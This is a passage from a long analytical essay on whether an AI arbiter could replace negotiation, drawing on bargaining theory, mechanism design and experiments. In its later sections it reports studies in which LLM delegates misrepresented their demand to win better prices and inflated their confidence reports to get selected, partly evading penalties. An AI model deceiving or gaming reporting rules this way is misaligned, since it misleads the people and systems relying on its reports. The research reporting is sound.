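An arbiter's designers also have to choose settings that affect the result. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that the same model reached very different deals when researchers assigned it different personas. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) kept the rules and incentives fixed, changed only the language, and found that buyer-seller negotiations ran much longer in Punjabi than in English. If A speaks English and B speaks Punjabi, the designers have no obviously neutral language for the talks.

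### Copying human deals or correcting them

A model that predicts human deals well may miss the Nash solution, because people often miss it. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) used two collections of human negotiations, one in which pairs of people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip and another in which they divided books, hats and balls. The researchers scored each model by the Nash product of its deals, as a percentage of the highest product possible. A network trained to reproduce the human outcomes scored 62 per cent on the books, hats and balls, and 0.03 per cent on the camping supplies.

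They then built a model that refines random numbers, step by step, into a utility for each party. During the last steps, they steered it towards a higher Nash product and away from deals that left either party below its outside option. This raised its score from 67.5 to 88.7 per cent on the books, hats and balls, and from 5.6 to 54.2 per cent on the camping supplies. On artificial problems with known solutions, it reached 99.45 per cent.

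The camping scores look too low to reflect human bargaining alone. In Zhu and colleagues' scenario, student pairs secured most of the joint gain. The camping scores multiply the two sides' gains, which is a harsher measure because the product is close to zero when either side gains almost nothing, but it is hard to believe that this happened to most of the campers. Some of the shortfall may come from Singh and colleagues' model, which describes each party with only three numbers and assumes that the possible deals fill a quarter-circle, whatever the goods.

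Their explanation for the general pattern is more convincing. People fix on the first offer or accept an early deal without looking for a better one, and a model trained on their deals learns to do the same. The push towards the Nash solution counteracts this, but an arbiter that applied it would be recommending a deal instead of predicting one.

### Would better models close the gap?

Much of this evidence comes from models that are already old. Peng and colleagues, who had used GPT-4.1, found no clear improvement when they tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Better models might still predict people accurately, but Peng and colleagues argue that developers first need to know which errors to fix.

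Park and colleagues' results give the reply more support. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to a generic model than to the people they represented, but Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. They also trained a smaller model further on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it reached 75.2 per cent accuracy on the attitude survey, close to the participants' own 79.5. The two teams asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but accurate simulation of people's attitudes looks achievable. The economic games remain harder. The extra training reduced the error to 0.24, but the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

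Another difficulty is that people are inconsistent. Some of the difference between a person's two sets of answers is measurement error, but some may be real. If B would settle for 35 on one day and 45 on another, the most accurate simulation possible would give a probability for each figure. The arbiter still has to put one deal into effect, and the average, 40, may be one that A and B would not have made on either day.

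Suppose, though, that the arbiter has perfect copies of A and B, and that the real A and B would discover nothing new by talking. When the arbiter runs the copies through Rubinstein's game, A gets 71.4 if A speaks first and 64.3 if B speaks first. Both predictions are correct for their speaking order. Better models would make each more reliable, but the arbiter still wouldn't know which one to use.

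Sometimes law or custom sets the procedure. If the seller of a house always names a price first, the arbiter can copy that, and a good enough simulation could then arrive at the terms the parties would have reached. Often, though, the parties would also have contested the procedure, including who speaks first and when the talks end. The arbiter could simulate that contest, but the new simulation would need its own procedure. At some point a designer has to decide how the simulation begins, and in this example that decision moves 7.1 of the 100 from one party to the other.

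## What do parties learn only by negotiating?

The example with perfect copies of A and B assumed that the real parties would discover nothing new by talking. But in the original negotiation, B mentioned the debt only after A had produced the buyer's letter, and the debt changed the deal. Suppose that early payment saves B a penalty of 6 and costs A nothing. The terms they agreed, 60/40 with B paid first, leave A 40 better off than no deal and B 46 better off. An arbiter that never hears of the debt returns a plain 60/40, and B pays the penalty needlessly. An arbiter that knew about the debt would have a surplus of 86 to divide, and Nash's rule would give A 63 and B 37, still with B paid first.

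### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek based a case against central planning on facts like B's debt. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no one has all the facts about resources and preferences that a planner would need to work out the best use of those resources by logic alone. The facts are scattered among millions of people as "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows which properties are briefly available. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statisticians lose them when they lump together things that differ in place or quality.

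Hayek argued that prices get around this problem in a market. If tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why. Two negotiating parties may have no market price to go by, so this part of his argument doesn't apply to them. But like people in a market, they often can't tell which of their facts matter until somebody proposes something. B, for example, had no reason to mention a debt when describing a fair split.

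Some knowledge is also tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't put into words. An experienced boat buyer may turn down a hull without being able to say what is wrong with it. An offer lets the buyer act on this knowledge by refusing, without having to describe it.

A modern arbiter would start with far more information than Hayek's planner had. If it could read B's email and bank statements, it would find the loan agreement in seconds. Less knowledge is therefore unwritten than before, and how much the remainder matters will vary from deal to deal. One hint comes from Park and colleagues' experiment, in which two hours of interviews made a model better at predicting people's attitudes but not their choices in games for money. Either the interviews left out whatever drove those choices, or the model failed to find it there.

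### Preferences that form during the talks

Hayek's problem was that the facts are spread among too many people, but the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reasons to doubt that people always have a preference to begin with. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they showed people pairs of gambles. One might offer a 99 per cent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1, and the other a 33 per cent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing \$2. On average the two are worth almost the same. Many people chose the safer gamble, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

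Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. In later work they described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people work them out when asked, and how they are asked affects the answer. So an arbiter may get one ranking of the possible deals by asking B for a minimum price and another by asking B to choose between them. The arbiter can't call either ranking a mistake about what B wanted all along.

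Some preferences stay the same however anyone asks about them, such as B's preference for 40 over 30. Construction matters most for trade-offs that people rarely face, such as a divorcing parent's choice between keeping the house and having the children for an extra night each week. Negotiation doesn't reveal a truer preference, since a high opening offer can distort what people think they want, just as a badly framed question can. But parents who negotiate weigh offers they would have to live with, and they learn what the other parent wants in return. An arbiter working from a questionnaire they filled in beforehand uses preferences they formed without that information.

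### Deals that were not on the list

The analyst in Kıbrıs's account begins by listing every possible agreement. In many negotiations, drawing up that list is a large part of the work. As *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021) points out, bargainers often have to decide which issues an agreement will cover as well as agree on a price. An employer and a recruit may start with the wage and end up discussing bonuses, flexible hours and remote work.

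Parties can gain by trading one issue against another. If two days a week at home are worth 5 to a recruit and cost the employer 2, they can add the days, cut the wage by 3.5 and each be 1.5 better off. But they can make this trade only if someone brings up working from home.

An arbiter should be good at finding trades. It could draw on thousands of earlier contracts, test far more combinations than two people would, and suggest a concession without seeming weak. It is more likely to miss a trade that depends on something specific to the parties, such as when B's debt is due.

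### Signals that cost something

Parties also learn from the losses the other side is willing to accept. Suppose a firm tells its union it can't afford a pay rise. This proves little, because a prosperous firm has as much reason to say it as a struggling one. The rise would cost the firm 30 over the life of the contract. A strike would cost a prosperous firm 10 a week in lost profit, but a struggling firm only 2, because it has less profit to lose. The union calls a strike and will drop its demand if the firm holds out for four weeks. Holding out would cost a prosperous firm 40, more than the rise, but a struggling firm only 8, so a firm that holds out is probably struggling.

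A prosperous firm would lose 40 by holding out and save only 30, so it grants the rise. A struggling firm would lose 8 to save 30, so it holds out. The firm's response therefore shows the union which kind of firm it faces. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative because a bluffing firm would lose more than it saved.

An arbiter that simulates the strike has to enter a figure for the firm's weekly profit. The simulated firm holds out if the figure is 2 and gives in if it is 10, so the result depends on a number the arbiter already had. The real firm loses nothing in either case. If the number came from the firm, the union has no more reason to believe it after the simulation than before.

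A real strike causes considerable waste, since the workers lose wages too, and an audit could often answer the same question for less. But an audit, unlike the simulation, brings in new evidence about the real firm. Strikes and standoffs also reveal some things that aren't in any accounts, such as how much hardship the union's members will put up with, or how far one of Fearon's states would go to hold a province.

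Delay can also be a signal. In Rubinstein's basic model, where each side knows everything about the other, the parties agree at once. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* reports that only about 17 per cent of the real exchanges in its data ended with immediate agreement on the buyer's first offer. Others ended in late agreement or breakdown, sometimes after several offers. Models in which the parties have private information can account for all these outcomes, although some delays may have occurred simply because a seller was busy.

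### The limit on what a simulation can add

The simulated strike is an instance of a general result in information theory. Let X be B's true preferences. Let D be all the data that the arbiter has about B, including whatever it absorbed in training about people like B, and let S be the output of its simulation. B's preferences can affect the output only through the data, which information theorists write as X → D → S. The mutual information between X and D, written I(X; D), is the amount by which learning D reduces uncertainty about X, measured in bits. The data-processing inequality is then

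I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D).

For someone who already has D, the output S adds no information about X, because it is calculated from D, perhaps with some random numbers. D and S together therefore carry exactly as much information about X as D does. S alone can't carry more than the two together, so it can't carry more than D.

Suppose the lowest share B would accept is either 30 or 40, with equal probability, which is one bit of uncertainty. The arbiter has a report on B of a kind that is right four times out of five, which provides about 0.28 bits. Even a million simulated negotiations would carry at most 0.28 bits about B's limit. B's answer to a single real offer of 35 would supply the whole bit, provided B would accept it with a limit of 30 and refuse it with a limit of 40.

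The inequality implies less than it may seem to, because it ignores the effort of working things out. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, so finding them adds no information in this sense, even if it takes years. Similarly, A's and B's files may contain everything needed for a deal that neither has noticed, and a simulation may find it. If the data already include everything that matters to the deal, the limit does not matter. The inequality also applies to A, who can learn about B only from what B says and does. Actual negotiation has an advantage when it produces new data, as when an offer prompts an answer that nobody had recorded.

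The distinction matters for Levine and colleagues' cost calculation, in which simulated bargaining reduces uncertainty about the parties' gains. A simulation can reduce a system's uncertainty about what its data imply, but if the data are wrong about B, running it longer can make the system more certain of the wrong answer. The system would need information from B to correct the error.

### What talking adds in experiments

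Economists have measured some of what communication contributes. In a common experiment, a buyer knows what an item is worth to them and a seller knows what it costs them, but neither knows the other's figure. Each submits a sealed offer. They trade only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, and the price they trade at is the midpoint of the two offers.

A buyer has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, and a seller has a reason to ask for more than their cost. When the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the standard prediction is that the buyer bids 2v/3 + 8.3 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 25. A buyer with a value of 60 therefore bids 48.3, a seller with a cost of 45 asks for 55, and they miss a trade with a gain of 15. Under this prediction, people trade only when the gain is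 at least 25, and they secure about 84 per cent of the total gain available. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other trading rule would do better here with strategic traders.

*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) reports that traders who could communicate before making offers beat the theoretical benchmark, especially when they talked face to face. The researchers traced the improvement to what they called dyadic strategies, in which two people settle on a single price that reflects both of their private figures. The buyer at 60 and the seller at 45 might agree on 52.5 and both write it down. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) compares face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in a similar game, and also finds that communication helps people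 do better than economic theory predicts.

An arbiter that relied on the standard model would predict no trade between a buyer who values the good at 60 and a seller who values it at 45, and would probably be wrong about real people who could talk. A better model would include the conversation, but the price the pair settle on depends on two private figures, which the traders in the experiment supplied themselves.

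People don't always tell the truth when they negotiate face to face. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) gave sellers a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers a value of 30 or 90. In theory, strategic traders could complete every worthwhile trade without talking, if low-cost sellers and low-value buyers all named 30 and the rest all named 70. In practice, they didn't complete them all. Face-to-face talk raised efficiency because people revealed their costs or values or agreed on one price, but some traders misstated their costs or values, and some worthwhile trades still failed.

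Evidence from a real market is consistent with the laboratory findings. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach messages to their offers when haggling, while mobile app users still could not. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used this difference to estimate the effect of messages on bargaining. About 44 per cent of bargaining sessions ended in a sale. Among those who used messages, they raised the chance of a sale by 8 percentage points, which cut breakdowns by 14 per cent. The effect grew over four weeks, apparently because sellers were learning what to write.

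Some of the benefit of negotiating may come from people's presence rather than the facts they reveal. Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, found that people bargaining through digital media made efficient decisions 22.5 percentage points less often than people bargaining face to face. People can type a number as easily as say it, so presence itself seems to matter, perhaps because people find it harder to be selfish towards someone in front of them. An arbiter could not recover that part of the effect by collecting more data, though it might still recommend the efficient deal.

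Real negotiators also leave much undiscovered. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* analysed about 265,000 negotiations over wholesale used cars. It estimated that 17 to 24 per cent of pairs failed to trade even though both could have gained, losing 12 to 23 per cent of the available gains. Private information alone did not explain these losses. An arbiter that computes a deal from only fairly good data might therefore do better than an ordinary negotiation, with its misunderstandings and missed deals.

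### Language models with something to hide

AI delegates can also learn from each other's offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer knew whether expected demand for a product was 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. In up to ten rounds, they exchanged offers and messages about how many units to trade and for how much money. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, are no longer the most capable.

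In the main set of negotiations, the models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and secured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, before any deduction for delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so a seller could often work out the buyer's level of demand from the opening bid. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed about 60 units, the average of the two possibilities.

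In the experiment, buyers with high demand posed as buyers with low demand in about 14 per cent of their turns, presumably to get a lower price. Buyers with low demand almost never misrepresented theirs. Impatient buyers hid high demand least often, although theory predicts that they should do it most.

An arbiter that didn't know the real buyer's demand could not learn it by rerunning this experiment, because it would first have to assign the simulated buyer a demand of 80 or 40. If it chose at random and the simulated buyer then asked for 78 units, the bid would show only which number the arbiter had chosen.

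The study also shows that actual negotiation between AI delegates can lose the information in costly signals. Liang and Xu told both models how patient each side was, and patience affected the split far more than any other factor they varied. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 70.9 per cent of the surplus, while impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40.2 per cent. But a firm can set its delegate's patience by typing a number into the prompt, whatever waiting costs the firm. A few extra rounds between models take seconds, so if a delegate holds out for ten rounds, the other side learns little about how long the firm behind it could afford to wait. Holding out is informative only if the delay costs the firm money, for example because its goods are sitting in a port.

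### When asking becomes negotiating

An arbiter can add to the data it starts with. It can ask B whether any payments fall due soon, give B real choices instead of hypothetical ones, try the terms for a month, or pay an accountant to inspect the firm's books. Each of these adds to D and so raises the limit on what the simulation can reveal. Suppose the arbiter thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B has a debt like the one in the example. Finding the debt would add 6 to the surplus, so asking about it would add 1.5 on average, which is well worth a minute of B's time.

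Negotiators often don't go to that much trouble. In the experiments in *Costs of Implementation*, people accepted less efficient trades to avoid more rounds of bargaining, especially when they had other deals left to make. A patient arbiter might therefore learn things the parties would not have bothered to find out. But the arbiter still has to think of the right questions, and B has to answer truthfully.

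As the arbiter's questions get closer to the terms, they can turn the process into actual negotiation. Asking B when a loan falls due only collects a fact, and asking whether B would accept 36 with early payment is only a survey if nothing depends on the answer. But suppose B says no, the arbiter tells A that 36 was not enough, and A agrees to go to 37. B has now refused an offer and A has improved it, so they are negotiating through the arbiter, even if they never speak to each other.

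An exchange can produce considered preferences and costly signals when a party can stop a deal by refusing it. B then has a reason to think hard before answering, and risks losing a deal by saying no. If the arbiter can impose 36 whatever B says, B's answer is just another piece of data for the arbiter.

Parties can negotiate without seeing each other's numbers. In *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, Comola and Fafchamps (2025) tested markets in which players bargained with hidden bids. These markets were twice as efficient as one without bargaining, and most of the benefit went to the players, particularly the buyers, rather than to the silent auctioneer. Some players lost worthwhile trades by holding out for a larger share of a surplus whose size they didn't know.

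An arbiter could run a similar process for A and B, and it would learn about the debt and the letter while they saw only the final terms. But to learn this, it would have to give up on settling the matter without a negotiation. The process would also give B a reason to be less than frank, because once B realises that turning down 36 brings an offer of 37, B may turn down 37 as well, even if B would have been glad to take 36.

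## Why would parties misreport their interests to an arbiter, and can rules prevent it?

When an arbiter decides who gets what using only the parties' reports, both parties have a reason to distort them. A party can push for more through its report, without refusing any offer.

### Inflating an outside option

In the original example, A's outside option is 20, B's is 0, and Nash's rule gives A 60 and B 40. Suppose the arbiter can't check what A would get elsewhere. If A claims 40, the arbiter calculates a surplus of 60, splits it evenly and gives A 70. Each 1 that A adds to its claim raises its payoff by 0.5, so against an honest B, A could claim 99 and receive 99.5.

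B has the same incentive. If A claims 40 and B claims 20, the arbiter returns to 60/40 and the two lies cancel out. But if A claims 70 and B claims 40, the claims add up to 110, and the arbiter concludes that no deal is possible. A leaves with 20 and B with nothing, so together they lose a real surplus of 80.

How much A should claim depends on what A expects B to claim. If B claims 40, A does best to claim 60, which uses up the whole apparent surplus and gives A 60. If B claims 25, A does best to claim 75. Any two claims that add up to 100 are stable in this way, as long as A gets at least 20. These are also the stable outcomes of Nash's demand game, so A and B are still bargaining, but now through the forms they fill in, without hearing each other's offers.

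An arbiter can make outside options harder to exaggerate by counting only those a party can document. A has the buyer's letter for 20 and would have to forge one for 40. But no letter shows how badly B wants a deal or how much B fears losing it.

### Pretending not to mind risk

In the original example, a B who dislikes risk gets about 27 under Nash's rule, but could get 40 by claiming to value money in proportion to its amount. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this kind of misreporting in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. According to Kıbrıs's summary, each party does best under Nash's rule by appearing as tolerant of risk as it can, whatever the other does. When they are dividing a single good, both do this and get equal shares.

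The parties still divide the whole good when they lie in this way. But the arbiter learns nothing by asking about risk, because cautious and bold parties give the same answer. A cautious party may well prefer this outcome to the one honest answers would produce.

Lying becomes more complicated when there are several goods to divide, because the parties can also misstate which ones they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed a game in which two parties report utility functions and a bargaining rule picks the division. One stable outcome is the division they would reach if they had equal budgets and bought goods according to their true preferences at market-clearing prices. Sobel proved this for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Strategic parties may therefore end up with the same division under either rule, even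 if designers consider one fairer.

In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2002) extended the analysis to larger groups whose preferences meet a certain condition. Kıbrıs also warned that outcomes other than the market-like ones may be inefficient once the parties have distorted their reports. A planner could guarantee the market-like outcomes by accepting only reports in which each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. The parties could not then describe their preferences fully, but the result would suit their true preferences better.

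### An arbiter that bluffs for both sides

An arbiter can also choose a rule under which nobody gains by lying, which economists call an incentive-compatible rule. The revelation principle is the best formal argument that computing a bargain can replace negotiating one. Myerson (2007) explains the principle in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. It states that an arbiter can match any equilibrium of any negotiation while making honesty the best policy for everyone. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party could do better by changing only its own.

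Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, construct the arbiter's rule like this:

1. Take a negotiation and one of its equilibria, which specifies what every possible type of buyer and seller would do, bluffs included.
2. Ask each party, in confidence, for its private information.
3. Compute what each party would have done in the negotiation, given that information.
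4. Put into effect the outcome that those moves would have produced.

The sealed-offer game from the trading experiments shows why this works. A buyer with a value of 80 bids 61.7, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7, and they trade at 56.7. The arbiter instead asks for the true figures, 80 and 40, shades them as the traders would have done, which Myerson calls "simulated lying", and announces a price of 56.7. If the buyer claims a value of only 70, the arbiter bids 55 on the buyer's behalf. The buyer could have bid 55 in the original game but chose 61.7 because it was the better bid given what the buyer knew, so lying to the arbiter brings no advantage.

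The arbiter also reproduces the negotiation's failures. It now knows that a buyer who values the item at 60 and a seller who values it at 45 could gain 15 between them, but it must still announce no deal. If it made exceptions, later buyers would understate their values to get a lower price, because they would no longer risk losing the trade.

An example of Myerson's shows that an arbiter can sometimes improve on a badly designed negotiation. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 100 or 20 to a buyer, and all four combinations are equally likely. In three of them the buyer values the object more, so trade is worthwhile. A naive arbiter recommends trading at the midpoint of the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty but 45 from claiming 80. In one equilibrium, sellers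 at 0 and buyers at 100 both lie 60 per cent of the time, and 52 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail to happen.

Myerson's better plan removes the incentive to lie. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 100, they trade at 50. If only one of them reports being eager to trade, the arbiter allows the trade with probability five sixths, at a price that gives that party all the profit. A seller at 0 then expects 33.3 whether he lies or tells the truth. The parties miss one worthwhile trade in nine, and Myerson shows that no other plan would miss fewer.

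The principle doesn't specify which equilibrium the arbiter should match. The naive midpoint plan has two more. In one, the seller always claims 80 and all trades take place at 90. In the other, the buyer always claims 20 and the price is always 10. The arbiter can reproduce any of these equilibria perfectly, but, as with the choice of who speaks first, it can't infer from what both parties want which one they would have settled into.

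### What honesty depends on

Parties do best by reporting honestly only if they can trust the arbiter to keep to its rule after it learns their secrets. An arbiter with interests of its own may prefer a different rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when values and costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a profit-seeking broker arranges a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 50. This rule produces only half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of those. The traders still do best by reporting honestly under this rule, so honest reports don't prove that an arbiter is serving the parties.

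The reports must also stay confidential until both are in, because a leak from the arbiter's files could remove the incentive to report honestly. Under Myerson's better plan, a seller who values the item at 0 and knew that the buyer had reported 100 would expect 66.7 from lying and only 50 from honesty.

Collusion can do the same when there are more than two parties. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder acting alone can gain by lying. But suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 80 and 50. If the second agrees with the first to stay out, the price falls from 80 to 50, and the two can share the 30 saved. An arbiter for many states or companies would face alliances of this kind.

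The principle also assumes that reporting takes no effort and leaves nothing out. A party must be able to tell the arbiter everything that would have affected its behaviour in the negotiation, but a form can omit facts like B's debt.

The arbiter must also know what the parties believe about each other. In Myerson's plan, the probability of five sixths works only because the seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to value the object at 100 or 20. If the seller instead believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the buyer values it at 100, the seller gains 40 on average by lying and only 36.7 by being honest.

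Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, looked for the best rules that don't depend on knowing the traders' beliefs. They proved that these rules are equivalent to posting a price, possibly chosen at random, that both traders must accept for the trade to happen. When values and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a fixed price of 50 achieves 75 per cent of the possible gains, a modest loss compared with the 84 per cent achieved by the best rule that relies on known beliefs. But an arbiter that posts a price is making the traders an offer instead of computing the deal they would have struck.

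### What no rule can achieve

Even a trustworthy arbiter cannot always make honesty the best choice for every party. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle, in 1973. He is also one of the two people behind the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that use the parties' rankings, and no element of chance, to choose among three or more options. Suppose that any option can win and that the parties may rank the options in any order. If honesty is always best for everyone, whatever the others report, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the same party's favourite.

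Suppose an arbiter must choose a site for a shared laboratory from X, Y and Z. Party A prefers them in the order X, Y, Z, and party B in the order Y, X, Z. The arbiter asks each party for a ranking, gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, and breaks ties by lot. If both parties are honest, X and Y tie on three points. Either party can make its favorite win by ranking the other's favorite last, if the other is honest. If both do this, all three sites get two points, and Z, which both parties like least, has a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

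The theorem is consistent with the revelation principle, because Myerson's version makes honesty best only when the other parties are honest too. The theorem also allows exceptions when the arbiter knows something about the parties' preferences in advance. For example, an arbiter may know that buyers prefer low prices and sellers prefer high ones. It can use this knowledge by posting a price, since neither side can gain by accepting a bad price or refusing a good one.

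Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know what the item is worth to themselves but not to the other, when it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile. They proved that no rule can complete every worthwhile trade while keeping both parties honest, leaving neither expecting to lose by taking part, and using no outside money. If the two values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, no rule that meets those last three conditions can achieve more than 27/32 (about 84 per cent) of the possible gains, which is what strategic traders reach in the sealed-offer game.

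An arbiter would need a large subsidy to get both parties to report honestly. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither could get a better price by lying. With a value of 60 and a cost of 45, the buyer pays 45, the seller receives 60, and the arbiter covers the difference of 15. Over all possible pairs, the arbiter would pay an average of 16.7, which is as much as the trades are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

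Later work qualifies this result. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that money adds to a person's utility at a constant rate, and found that fully efficient trade becomes possible if private information doesn't affect people's utility too strongly. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that in a similar setting the most efficient rule always favours leaving things as they are, so parties who like the present arrangement would benefit even under the best-designed arbiter.

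These limits apply to actual negotiation as much as to an arbiter. If strategic parties could beat the 84 per cent by haggling, then by the revelation principle an arbiter could get the same result with a rule, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such rule exists. Real traders who talked to each other did beat the benchmark in experiments, apparently because many were more candid than the theory assumes. An arbiter that guarded against liars would turn away some honest pairs who could have reached a deal on their own.

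An arbiter that can compel people to take part can avoid the limit and achieve more efficient outcomes than voluntary negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already designed fully efficient rules under which people report honestly and no subsidy is needed, but some people expect to lose by taking part. In the example with figures from 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 100 and a buyer with no use for the good have nothing to gain from trading. Under any such rule, they would still lose an average of 16.7 between them, so the arbiter would have to stop them from walking away.

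### Do AI delegates tell the truth?

An arbiter may receive its reports from AI delegates, which some evidence suggests are more honest than people. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models act for participants in markets that match pairs, such as workers with employers or pupils with schools. The models negotiated freely in some markets and submitted rankings to a central procedure in others. The central procedure generally produced more efficient and more stable matches, meaning that fewer pairs of participants would both have preferred each other to the matches they got.

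Under two of the procedures, the models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. One was deferred acceptance, in which applicants work down their lists while the other side holds its best offer so far. The other was a more efficient variant that does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. The models' honesty did not come from understanding the incentives, since a third procedure, under which lying never helps, did not always produce more truthful reports than the variant did.

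Other models readily exaggerated their confidence when they had something to gain. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of six agents whose reported confidence in their own work decided which two contributions the group would use. They first asked each agent how likely its contribution was to be relevant. They then asked again with the same contribution and evidence, but told the agent how it would benefit from selection. Average reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they repeated the question neutrally. Of the agents that could get themselves selected by exaggerating, 95.8 per cent did so.

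Penalising inaccurate reports reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of those agents still exaggerated enough to be selected. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is tiny for a small lie, while an agent that is selected gets the full benefit. For example, an agent that gains 0.1 from selection and must add 0.2 to its report to be selected faces a penalty of only 0.04.

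Zhou and colleagues then had the system deduct the value of being selected from each agent's payoff, and gave the agents a tool that calculated what each possible report would earn them. With the penalty alone, agents with this tool raised or lowered their reports enough to change the selection 75.3 per cent of the time. Two versions of the deduction cut this to 2.1 and 0.8 per cent. The deduction works only if the system knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent, which is feasible when the system itself provides the benefit. An arbiter between A and B would need to know what a better deal is worth to each of them, which is what they have a reason to misreport.

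The two studies are compatible. Hoshino and colleagues' models were mostly truthful when asked for a ranking, while Zhou and colleagues' models had exact information about what they would gain by exaggerating. A company that tells its delegate to get the best terms it can creates conditions closer to those in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

A delegate may also have no stable valuation to report. Guo (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that standard truthful auctions fail when the value a language model puts on an item depends on the wording of its prompt. A rule that rewards a delegate for reporting its valuation honestly can't make that valuation match what the principal wants.

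People can mislead AI systems in the same way. Developers train language models on human ratings, and a rater who knows this has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three raters want a chatbot's caution set at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer uses the average, 50. The third rater can raise it to 56.7 by asking for 100. If the first responds by asking for 0, the average returns to 50, but the developer now has false information about what two of the raters want.

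The median would prevent this. It stays at 50 whether the third rater asks for 80 or 100, and if each rater just wants a setting as close as possible to their ideal, none can gain by lying. But the median doesn't reflect how much each rater cares about an issue, and trades between issues depend on that.

### Watching instead of asking

An arbiter could infer the parties' interests from their actions instead of asking about them. This works best with old records. If A wrote to a friend last year about a buyer's offer of 20, A wasn't trying to influence an arbiter. Actions can also be harder to fake than words, because a party that pretends to have a high limit has to turn down real money.

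Once the parties know the arbiter is watching, though, they have a reason to act differently. Suppose B turns down a sale elsewhere that would have brought a profit of 5. The arbiter concludes that B is hard to please and awards B an extra 2 in each of its next nine settlements, so B gives up 5 and gains 18. If only one settlement remained, B would lose 3 overall, so the danger is greatest when an arbiter serves the same parties repeatedly. Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers held back output because planners raised the next year's target for any factory that beat the current one.

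An arbiter that watches the parties is still, formally, applying a rule that turns their moves into an outcome, and those moves now include everything it can see. If a party loses nothing by pretending, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies as before. The arbiter learns more from behaviour than from a report only when a party would lose more by pretending than it would gain, as the prosperous firm would have in the strike. AI delegates could reduce that loss, since a firm can have its delegate haggle over thousands of small purchases at almost no cost to build a record of stubbornness.

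The arbiter could catch more misreporting by watching the parties more closely, but this would further reduce their privacy. It could also rely only on records made before the parties knew it would use them. That will work for a first dispute, but by the second, A and B will both know what the arbiter reads.

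## What does it cost to model people closely enough to bargain for them?

To predict a deal between A and B, an arbiter needs facts about them that negotiators usually keep to themselves. Holding those facts puts the parties' privacy at risk. Some philosophers and AI researchers also worry that a detailed enough model of a person would itself be someone the arbiter could harm.

### What a leaked limit costs

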